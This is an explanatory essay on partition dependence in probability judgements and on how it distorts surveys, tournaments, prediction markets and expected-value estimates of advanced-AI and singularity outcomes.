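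Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, records it as "mixed". Both descriptions fit a real effect whose size varies a lot from question to question, which is a reason to measure it for a given list instead of assuming a standard correction.

Their results also support one part of support theory, the prediction that people's probabilities that an event will and won't happen sum to 100%. The researchers asked for both probabilities for each event, and in nine of ten comparisons the averages summed to about 100%. The exception was IBM's shares in the one-of-many wording, where they summed to about 93.5%.

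### Markets

Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found partition dependence even in markets, where traders have money at stake and better-informed traders can profit from others' mistakes. They ran a two-hour laboratory market and a field experiment lasting several weeks, in which people traded on basketball and football World Cup results. In both, splitting an event into several contracts raised its implied probability, and combining events lowered their combined probability.

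The researchers also looked at existing markets in economic statistics and at horse races, where they couldn't control how the possibilities were divided. The racing data covered 6.3 million starts between 1992 and 2001. According to Caltech, bettors thought long shots had better odds when they were running against fewer horses. With the same invented weights, a horse with a true 3% chance would seem to have an 8.1% chance in a field of five, where an equal share is 20%, and a 4.6% chance in a field of twelve.

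Sonnemann and colleagues accept that a specialised alternative theory might explain any one of the four sets of results, but say that no such theory can explain all four. Errors in a market on singularity outcomes would probably be harder to correct than errors in these markets, since race bettors learn the result within minutes and can try again.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

In a scenario exercise, people imagine each future in detail rather than only reading a list. Consultants sell these exercises to companies as a cure for overconfidence. In *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes trying the method on political experts, who imagined ways Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy.

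According to Econlib, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards every outcome seemed more likely to them, and their probabilities for Canada totalled 158% on average. Tetlock explains that people start with the abstract idea of a breakup and explore increasingly specific versions, such as Quebec leaving and Alberta then drawing closer to the United States. Each story is vivid and plausible, and it becomes hard to keep the other possibilities in mind.

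Accuracy fell too, because the experts had raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Tetlock divides experts into foxes, who are open-minded and draw on many ideas, and hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but in this exercise the foxes who specialised in the topic were affected most. Hedgehogs dismissed the odd stories and changed their estimates less.

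This doesn't necessarily contradict Fox and Clemen's finding that knowledge reduces the bias, because the tasks were different. Knowledge helps people move away from equal shares, but it may also give them more material for convincing stories. An AI specialist can think of many more ways for an AI to escape human control than a layperson can, and each will sound more realistic.

The sum of 158% is more relevant to a singularity than the loss of accuracy, because probabilities that add up to 158% are a mistake on any subject. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made its breakup easier to believe was bound to make forecasts worse. But after a singularity, an outcome that now sounds outlandish may happen.

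### The case for long lists

Imagining more futures also corrects the error of reasoning as though one's own theory were certainly true. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, reports that when Tetlock examined how experts had reached their forecasts, their odds nearly always assumed that their own interpretation of the world was correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster is 90% confident in a theory that gives extinction a 2% probability, and would put it at 40% if the theory were wrong. The forecaster should report 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 5.8%, but will report 2% if they never consider the alternatives.

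In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues (2014) found that scenario training can help forecasters. In the first year of the tournament, they randomly assigned people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Scenario training took about 45 minutes and taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against letting the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes total more than 1. Probability training taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and avoid errors such as overconfidence.

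People given scenario training and people given probability training both did better than people with no training, and probability training helped more. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, the first-week scores of people working alone averaged 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training.

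These results are compatible with Tetlock's earlier ones. Most of the tournament's questions had two possible answers, so people weren't dividing probability among a long list of scenarios. The scenario module also combined several lessons, and the warning about totals may have prevented the error the political experts made. Together, the two studies suggest using a long list to find possibilities and a short one to assign the main probabilities.

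### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to make the probabilities sum to 1. Tetlock's experts needed to do this, but scaling their answers down can hide the error. If a forecaster puts survival at 80%, then writes five extinction stories and gives each 12%, the total is 140%. Dividing everything by 1.4 leaves survival at 57% and extinction at 43%, although the forecaster started with extinction at 20%. Forcing the sum to 1 also doesn't reveal the pull towards equal shares, because probabilities from the earlier formula already sum to 1 on every list.

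A second remedy is to compare a direct estimate of the probability of extinction with the sum of separate estimates for each kind of extinction. If the sum is higher, the forecaster should look for a danger that the direct estimate missed. If the forecaster can't name one, listing the kinds separately probably inflated the total.

Top-down estimates have their own bias, because each fork in a tree is a list of two options. If every fork is split evenly, extinction gets 1/2 when the first question is whether humans survive, but only 1/8 when it requires three "yes" answers. Splitting each of Carlsmith's six premises evenly gives 1/64, which may partly explain why long chains of premises produce low estimates.

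An analyst can also average the results from several partitions, but this doesn't necessarily bring the answer closer to the forecaster's belief. In the earlier table, the lists with two, ten and six categories gave extinction probabilities of 29%, 17% and 39%. Their average is 28%, well above the forecaster's belief of 20%. The average also depends on which lists the analyst chose, so someone could bias it by adding another list with many kinds of extinction.

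The differences between the answers are more useful. If the formula is right and the weight w on belief is the same for both lists, the answers from the lists with two and ten categories give two equations for w and the belief b:

0.29 = wb + (1 − w) × 0.5

0.17 = wb + (1 − w) × 0.1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.12 = 0.4 × (1 − w). So the weight on belief, w, is 0.7, the weight on equal shares is 0.3, and the belief is 0.2. Different people should see the two lists, since anyone who has just said 29% will be reluctant to say 17%.

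*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, by Clemen and Ulu, develops a correction from a model of the same form, in which a judgement combines support for an event with a prior belief that all the categories are equally likely. The basic idea is to subtract one judgement from another, which can cancel the part that comes from this prior. In this invented example, the forecaster answers a separate yes-or-no question about each outcome, so the equal share is always 1/2.

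| Question | Belief | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will humans die out? | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Will humans survive but lose control? | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Will humans keep control? | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.15 |

The analyst also asks whether humans will die out or lose control. The forecaster's belief in that is 0.50, so the formula gives a judged probability of 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50. Subtracting the 0.36 for losing control leaves 0.14 for extinction. Similar subtractions give 0.21 for losing control and 0.35 for keeping it. The three differences sum to 0.70, and dividing each by 0.70 recovers the original beliefs of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50.

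Clemen and Ulu report preliminary evidence that their method reduces partition dependence. They studied continuous variables, so the method may be better suited to forecasting when AGI will arrive than what will follow. The correction also magnifies ordinary inconsistency in people's answers. If each answer is typically off by three percentage points in either direction, a corrected probability in this example will typically be off by about six.

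Giving a range instead of a single number doesn't remove the bias. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009), the way the question divided the possibilities also influenced people who gave lower and upper probabilities. But when the suggested division conflicted with the correct one, some of them widened their ranges to include both answers. An analyst whose answers run from 17% to 39% depending on the list can do the same, and publishing that range gives readers more information than publishing the midpoint, 28%.

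### Language models as forecasters

Language models are convenient for these tests because they can answer the same question many times in separate sessions without remembering earlier answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests whether models' probabilities sum to 1 when exactly one of three labels applies to an item and each label is asked about separately. A model called Jev gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items. Its probabilities were closer to consistent when a question had only two answers, as support theory describes for people. But the explanation was that Jev gave too high a probability to any statement that a single label applied, and this excess is counted three times when there are three labels.

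The open model Qwen3.8-27B made the opposite mistake. Its probabilities summed to 0.71 on average, and to less than 1 on 132 items. These were labels, not forecasts, but they show that an analyst can't assume models share the human bias or correct for it in the same way. The forecasting system in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) prevents the probabilities of exclusive outcomes from totalling more than 100%, a cap that would catch Jev's error but not Qwen's.

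In their study of share return forecasts, Andrews and Sarkar usually asked their main model about one event per session. When they asked about all 14 related events together, the inconsistency in its forecasts nearly disappeared, and what was left was about the size of rounding errors. Averaging five answers to the same question helped only a little, since the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Of the irrelevant remarks they added to the prompt, the most harmful were that the person asking felt optimistic or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

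They also asked about returns on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, which nobody can check yet. The guaranteed profit from betting against the model's answers was three to four times as large as for the next day's returns. Asking about more distant dates may therefore make models less consistent, though the questions also differed in other ways.

Showing the model the full list made its probabilities consistent with each other, but a list of categories also biases people towards giving each category an equal probability. Andrews and Sarkar didn't test whether dividing the same returns into more ranges would change the totals. Someone using a model to forecast singularity outcomes could easily test this by giving it the two-category list in one session and the ten-category list in another, then comparing the probability of extinction.

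## What surveys, tournaments and markets have found

Several groups have put probabilities on the possible outcomes of advanced AI. The longest series of results comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Other estimates come from forecasting tournaments, expert panels and a play-money market. The figures differ widely, partly because the groups divided the outcomes into different categories.

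### Five outcomes on one scale

AI Impacts asks researchers to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will eventually exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers then divide a total probability of 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

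The five categories cover every possible future, but the survey doesn't define the boundaries between them, so two researchers may classify the same future differently.

The table shows the median answers from the 2016 survey, which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) summarises, and from a 2019 survey by a different team, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

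| Long-run effect | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% |
| Sum | 80% | 75% |

Each person's answers had to sum to 100%, but the medians don't. Suppose three people each give 90% to a different outcome and 5% to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is then 5%, and the three medians sum to 15%. Calculating an expected value from a survey therefore requires the means, which sum to 100%. In 2019 the means were 18% for neutral, 16% for bad and 7% for extremely bad, which leaves 59% for the two good outcomes together.

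The mean for "extremely bad" was more than three times the median because a minority of researchers gave it a high probability. 11% of the 2019 respondents gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 100%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 2,704 researchers' answers to the same question in the 2023 survey. The median for "extremely good" was 10%, half the 2016 figure. The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, as in 2016, and the mean was 9%, down from 14% in 2022.

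Sixty-eight percent of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

### The same risk in different words

AI Impacts also asked each researcher one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These are the 2023 results.

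| What the question asked about | People | Gave at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing this | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing this | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| AI advances causing this within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

The event in the second question is one way the event in the first could happen, so it can't be more probable. Yet the median answer to the second question was twice as high. Naming a cause may have brought the danger to mind, as support theory predicts.

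The difference between the 5% and 10% medians is smaller than it looks, because people favour round numbers and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. The shares who did so were 47% and 51%, a gap that could be chance with samples of this size. The third question adds a time limit, which lowered the answers, as expected.

The wording made a much larger difference to dates. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance to machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116, though the two events are nearly identical. Dates also depended on whether the question supplied the probability or the year. People asked to name a year for a 50% chance put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years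 away.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the first extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% in 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3%.

Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. Combining the 2023 results the same way gives about 47%. So researchers became more worried, but by less than the doubled median suggests. The answers were 21 months old when they were published.

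### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% in 2024. If worried people are more likely to take part, the results will be too pessimistic. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that this effect is small, because the invitation mentions only the future of AI progress and nearly everyone who starts the survey finishes it. In 2023, researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

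Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. Before a public event at Harvard on AI existential risk, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the first extinction question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend, but the Harvard audience also answered more than two years later.

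AI Impacts' sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because it is drawn from people who publish at six academic venues, where those companies now publish less.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first extinction question. Agreement among the models is weak evidence because many of them probably learned from the same published surveys and arguments.

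Some surveys ask people to choose an outcome rather than give probabilities. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected a good long-run effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. The 9.7% is the share of researchers who chose that outcome, not the probability they assigned to it. If all 103 had given an extremely negative effect a 20% probability and a good one 80%, none would have chosen "extremely negative".

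### Tournaments and panels

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, Karger and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the results:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

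The intervals measure uncertainty about each group's median, not the experts' uncertainty about the future. AI Impacts' questions include permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so the answers should be somewhat higher.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI, in what it calls an adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Neither group moved far towards the other. The concerned group, all specialists, ended with a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, with 0.12%.

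They also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and narrow the gap between them, but they estimated that one of the best would narrow it by only about one percentage point. They agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. So although the sceptics didn't think advanced AI was safe, they mainly doubted that it would cause an existential catastrophe this century.

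The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has divided the possibilities for AI in 2030 into slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it outperforms human software engineers and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert in 2025 gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one, which leaves about half for moderate progress. The three scenarios form a partition because LEAP asks which one the world will most resemble, and even a future that matches none of them exactly will be closest to one.

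These scenarios describe AI's capabilities, not how well people fare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert expected AI's effects to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century" by 2040, a category that includes both good and bad outcomes.

Medians also don't show how much the panel's experts disagreed. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave at most 30%.

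Other groups have counted much less severe outcomes as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. If the world carried on as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With practical safety measures, they put only five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

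A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina on Carlsmith's figures. By contrast, a LEAP question from spring 2026, which Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* describes, is about AI killing at least 10% of the world's population.

Several of the 24 risks can happen together, so they aren't a partition either. If 18 of them were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. They probably share causes, though, such as weak regulation.

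In an earlier survey, Clarke and colleagues (2021) asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely various scenarios were to have caused it. The scenarios included takeover by a superintelligence, gradual loss of human influence, war and deliberate misuse. The 75 who replied disagreed widely, and no scenario was a clear favourite.

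### A market on why things went well

Eliezer Yudkowsky asked the opposite question on Manifold, a prediction site where people trade with play money. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, he assumes that things go well and asks why. An outcome is "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the value of the best possible singularity and people alive at the time don't die or suffer some other awful fate.

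These were the prices on 23 February 2026. Each is the market's probability for that reason, given an okay outcome.

| Reason for the okay outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| Training an AI on human data and rewarding kindness simply works | 19% |
| AI advances slowly enough for safety research to keep up | 18% |
| Something wonderful that no other option describes | 16% |
| Alignment is easier than Yudkowsky predicts | 9% |
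| AI systems do the alignment research | 9% |
| Humanity delays AI and works desperately hard on alignment | 6% |
| A new kind of AI, much easier to align, replaces deep learning | 6% |
| Early AI makes civilisation saner and better at coordinating | 5% |
| A worldwide halt lasts until people can enhance themselves | 3% |
| Civilisation collapses first, and a wiser one follows | 1.9% |
| Competing AGIs keep each other in check, and humans get a share | 1.5% |
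| Early AGIs can't align their own successors, so they work with humans | 1.3% |
| An AI's strange motives happen to produce a universe of cheerful life | 1.3% |

Three more options shared the remaining 3%. The four in which AI advances slowly, alignment proves fairly easy or AI does the alignment work totaled 55%, while the two that depend on humanity delaying AI totaled 9%. Traders therefore thought that if things go well, the reason will probably be that the problem was easier than Yudkowsky believes.

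These prices assume an okay outcome, so they don't measure how likely one is. If a reader puts an okay outcome at 30% (an invented figure), the top option has an overall probability of 0.19 × 0.3, or 5.7%. Yudkowsky warns on the page that his list could make success look too likely, since he had written 15 stories about success and none about failure. The prices can't overstate the chance of success, since the market has no price for failure, but a reader of the list could still overestimate it.

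The options also overlap. If humanity delayed AI and used the time to have AI systems do the alignment research, two options would fit. Yudkowsky notes that the option about a saner civilisation can be true together with others. The prices therefore partly reflect traders' guesses about which option he would choose. In July 2025 he clarified that the "strange motives" option does not cover success that comes from careful alignment work.

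Readers also disputed his definition of "okay" in an online discussion of the market. One asked why 20% of the possible value should be okay but 0.00002% should not, when even that share of the universe might feel wonderful to the people living in it. Another thought it odd to count a perfected civilisation spanning hundreds of galaxies as a loss. The reply was that the threshold was "arbitrary and personal".

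The dispute is about whether value grows in proportion to resources. If it does, the smaller share is worth a millionth as much as 20%, and losing the rest is nearly as bad as extinction. But if people care mainly about surviving and living well, going from extinction to the smaller share matters more than going from the smaller share to 20%.

The threshold also affects the options. One trader argued that a new civilisation could never achieve 20% of the possible value after a collapse, because too much of the universe would have moved out of reach by then. Another thought it depended on how well the new civilisation used what the old one had left behind.

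Yudkowsky's market copies an earlier one by Isaac King but offers different options. The title of King's market refers to surviving AGI, which is an easier condition to meet than an okay outcome. A third version lets users write their own answers. Comparing prices across the three could show whether the list of options affects the result, but only for reasons that mean the same thing in each market. The markets would also have different traders, which could explain some of the differences in price.

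### Why the market can hardly pay out

If AI kills everyone, no trader can collect. If people survive but the outcome isn't okay, no option is correct, and Manifold could at best return the stakes. If the outcome is okay, someone has to establish that it achieves at least 20% of the greatest possible value, although the market closes in 2200, before most of that future has happened.

Traders can still profit by selling to someone who will pay more, so the prices may reflect guesses about other traders as much as about AI. Traders also have little reason to correct small errors. Someone certain that a 1.5% option is worthless would have to tie up 98.5 units to win 1.5, perhaps for more than a century. One user advised another to sell and put the money into questions that resolve sooner. The other replied that he bet mainly to inform people with influence over research.

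A single trader can also move the low-probability options substantially. One reported buying the "strange motives" option from 1% up to 8%, reasoning that many kinds of superintelligence might decide to fill the universe with happy experience. By February 2026 it had fallen back to 1.3%. The market is a useful record of which scenarios its traders find plausible, but its prices are much less well supported than those in a market on next month's election.

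### Pooling experts who use different lists

An analyst can't average forecasts category by category when the experts have divided the possibilities differently. The usual methods for combining forecasts require all the experts to use the same categories. In *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently*, Bordley (2009) warns that forcing them to do so can make their answers less informative, since people often think about a problem in different ways. He proposes a method that lets each expert keep their own categories.

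The first step is to find categories fine enough to express everybody's answers. In an invented example, one expert divides the future into extinction and survival, and gives extinction a 20% chance. Another divides it by whether humans keep control, and gives a 50% chance that they do. Three categories can express both answers: humans die out, survive without control, or keep control. If the analyst accepts both figures, the middle category must get 30%, although neither expert estimated it.

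Now a third expert puts survival without control at 40%, so the three figures sum to 110%. When experts judge different but related events, their combined answers can contradict each other in this way. *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* aims to find the consistent probabilities that best represent the whole group.

One way to correct the experts' figures is to choose the probabilities that add up to 100% and have the smallest total squared difference from the originals. Here that means subtracting a third of the excess from each, which gives 16.7%, 36.7% and 46.7%. Scaling all three down in proportion gives 18.2%, 36.4% and 45.5%. The first method reduces the probability of extinction by a sixth and the second by an eleventh, so the choice of method matters most for the least probable outcomes.

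*Aggregating probabilistic forecasts from incoherent and abstaining experts* extends ordinary averaging to experts who contradict themselves or answer only some of the questions. It reports that this method was more accurate than rival methods on real forecasting data. Letting people skip questions would suit forecasts of singularity outcomes, since a specialist in AI alignment may have no useful opinion about how a treaty would affect dictatorships.

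These methods remove contradictions, but each expert's answers still depend partly on how long their list was.

Even when the categories are identical, the method of averaging can affect the combined estimate more than the evidence does. The two camps in the adversarial collaboration ended at 20% and 0.12%. The simple average of these is about 10%, while averaging the logarithms of their odds, another common method, gives about 1.7%.

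Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, explain that the right way to combine forecasts depends on why people disagree. If they have roughly the same information and make random errors, simple averaging works well. If each knows something the others don't, it is better to start from a shared prior, usually how often such events have happened in the past, and combine the amounts by which each person has moved from it. For a singularity there is no such record, and the two camps disagree about what the prior should be, so reporting both camps' medians is more informative than combining them by either method.

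### Evidence from 25-year forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast about the long-run effects of superintelligence yet. The closest substitute is a set of long-range political forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and scored in 2022. People estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that particular borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

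The scores below are the squared gap between the forecast and the result, averaged over all three periods. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Topic | Changes within 25 years | Specialists' error | Others' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries declaring nuclear weapons | 5 of 42 cases (12%) | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 9 of 40 cases (23%) | 0.097 | 0.092 |

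Forecasts became less accurate over longer periods but remained informative. On nuclear weapons, the specialists did better than a formula that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, they had no advantage over other forecasters, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons.

These results are some evidence that forecasters can say useful things about events 25 years away. But the samples were tiny, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects with known warning signs. For example, an observer in 1997 could already see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to test a nuclear bomb. A singularity would be fast and has no precedents, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that AI experts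 have no track record of predicting AGI.

The researchers also checked how much the scores depended on luck. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. One rare event can reverse a ranking of forecasters, and rare events matter most for a singularity.

People also tend to underestimate how quickly small risks add up over long periods. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year, independent of other years, becomes 63.4% over a century. This tendency may partly explain why the median answer to AI Impacts' extinction question was 5% both with and without a 100-year limit. The medians could also match because researchers expect most of the danger to come within the century.

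A good record on short-range forecasts also isn't enough to decide which group to believe. Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk may come partly from the same mistake that made them underestimate recent AI progress.

Scoring also cannot easily distinguish a forecaster who gives such disasters a 0.4% chance from one who gives them 5%. It would take about 60 independent cases without a disaster to make the 5% forecast look doubtful, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 5%, and extinction offers only one case.

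## Comparing options by expected value across many scenarios

To compare two options, a donor needs a probability and a value for each category of outcome, and an estimate of how far each option would shift the probabilities. A long list of categories and a short one should in principle rank the options the same way, but they often don't, because someone using a short list has to guess averages over outcomes that a long list would separate.

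### Splitting a category

Suppose a category G consists of several narrower ones, G₁ to Gₙ. The value of G is the average of their values, weighted by how likely each is if G happens:

V(G) = P(G₁|G) × V(G₁) + … + P(Gₙ|G) × V(Gₙ)

G adds P(G) × V(G) to the expected value of the whole list. By the chain rule, P(G) × P(G₁|G) is simply P(G₁), because G₁ can only happen if G does. Multiplying every term by P(G) therefore gives

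P(G) × V(G) = P(G₁) × V(G₁) + … + P(Gₙ) × V(Gₙ)

The right-hand side is the total contribution of the narrower categories when the analyst lists them separately, so splitting G doesn't change the expected value. If the total does change, either the analyst gave G a value that wasn't the average of its parts, or the split changed the probabilities, as it did in the experiments on partition dependence.

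A short list of scenarios is therefore harmless if its values are right. But anyone who scores "humans survive" at 50 out of 100 is assuming something about how likely the good and bad kinds of survival are, even if they never write the probabilities down. Dividing survival more finely, as Soares and Bensinger do with their value bins, makes those assumptions explicit but no easier to defend, because the probabilities come late in the tree, where people have the least evidence.

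### Survival and flourishing

Expected value can depend heavily on the numbers assigned to each scenario, as an invented example shows. Extinction is worth 0, and humans survive with probability 0.6. A surviving civilisation either flourishes, worth 100, or is mediocre, worth 1. If q is the probability of flourishing given survival, the expected value of survival is 100q + (1 − q), or 1 + 99q.

Option A raises the probability of survival from 0.60 to 0.61, which increases expected value by 0.01 × (1 + 99q). Option B leaves that probability at 0.60 and raises q by 0.01, which increases expected value by 0.6 × 0.01 × 99 = 0.594, whatever the initial value of q.

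| q | Value of survival | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.9 | 0.109 | 0.594 |
| 0.50 | 50.5 | 0.505 | 0.594 |
| 0.59 | 59.4 | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 90.1 | 0.901 | 0.594 |

A has the higher expected value only if q is above about 0.59. Two donors who agree on the risk of extinction and on what each option would achieve could still choose differently if one expects survivors to flourish and the other doesn't.

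Flourishing futures also contribute far more to the value of survival than mediocre ones. At q = 0.1, nine out of ten surviving futures are mediocre, but flourishing accounts for 10 of the 10.9 units. Doubling the value of a mediocre future adds only 0.9 to the value of survival, while doubling q adds 9.9, so an analyst's time is better spent on estimating q.

### Futures worse than extinction

Now suppose that some surviving futures are terrible, with a value of −100. They make up a share r of survival, which comes out of the mediocre share. Survival is then worth

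100q + (1 − q − r) − 100r = 1 + 99q − 101r

At q = 0.1, this falls to zero when r is about 0.108. If r is higher, option A does harm, because the extra survival it causes is on average worse than extinction. At the threshold, the overall probability of a terrible future is only 0.6 × 0.108, or about 6.5%.

This could easily be missed in a short list of scenarios. Someone might combine the mediocre and terrible futures into one category called "disappointing". At the break-even point, 88% of that category is mildly good futures, but its average value is about −11. Few people would think to give a negative score to a category whose typical member is slightly better than nothing.

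Option B still gains 0.594, as long as the additional flourishing futures would otherwise have been mediocre. A third option, C, moves one percentage point of probability, conditional on survival, from terrible futures to mediocre ones, and gains 0.6 × 0.01 × 101 = 0.606.

### Which categories matter

The difference in expected value between two options is the sum, over all categories, of the difference in probability times the category's value. A category with the same probability under both options therefore doesn't affect the comparison. To evaluate B or C, a donor doesn't need to know how bad extinction is, because neither option changes its probability. Option A moves probability from extinction to every kind of survival, so the donor needs a value for all of them.

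By the same rule, the donor can ignore the catch-all, whose value nobody can know, if neither option changes its probability. But a programme that prevents extinction also makes unlisted kinds of survival more likely, so the donor can't ignore them.

The donor also has to estimate the size of each shift, because one point of survival and one point of q may not cost the same. At q = 0.1 and with no terrible futures, A would be the better choice if the money needed to raise q by one point could instead raise survival by at least 5.5 points.

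### The best of many estimates

Errors in these estimates matter more when an analyst compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimate, because an option is more likely to come top if its error happened to be positive. The highest estimate therefore tends to be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. As an invented example, suppose ten grants would each really gain 0.5, and the estimates have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.81. With 100 grants, it will average about 1.00, twice the true gain.

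The usual correction is to move each estimate towards the average of all the options, by more if the estimate is noisier:

corrected estimate = average + k × (estimate − average)

Here k is the variance of the true gains divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Suppose true gains average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A grant with an estimate of 0.9 and a typical error of 0.2 has k = 0.2, and its corrected estimate is 0.58. A grant with an estimate of 0.7 and a typical error of 0.05 has k = 0.8, and its corrected estimate is 0.66. The second grant is the better choice, although its original estimate was lower.

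Comparisons of singularity outcomes are especially prone to the optimizer's curse. Slightly overestimating the chance of an extremely good outcome can put an option at the top of the ranking, and no evidence will reveal the error soon. The analyst also has to guess k, because nobody knows how widely the true gains vary. Even so, applying a rough correction is safer than trusting the uncorrected ranking.

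### One person's stake in AGI

In *Critique my model the EV of AGI to selfish individuals*, Ozzie Gooen estimated what AGI is worth to someone who cares only about their own future happiness. He considered only futures in which a single AGI takes control, and measured this value in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one year in full health counts as 1.

In Gooen's model, the individual either dies (about 99.7% probability), lives on indefinitely in a good way (about 0.25%), or lives on indefinitely in a bad way (about 0.16%). These approximate probabilities sum to slightly more than 100%. The expected value was 420 QALYs, with a 90% confidence interval of about −300 to 1,600.

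Death counts as 0, so the total depends entirely on two outcomes with a combined probability of less than half a percent. If good and bad lives were equally long, the total would be negative if a bad year were more than about 1.6 times as bad as a good year was good. Gooen assumed that bad outcomes were both less likely and less intense than good ones. One reader doubted this, arguing that most environments that keep people alive without being designed for their wellbeing would make them miserable. Gooen answered that an AI would have little use for humans in the long run, so if it kept them alive, it would probably be for their enjoyment.

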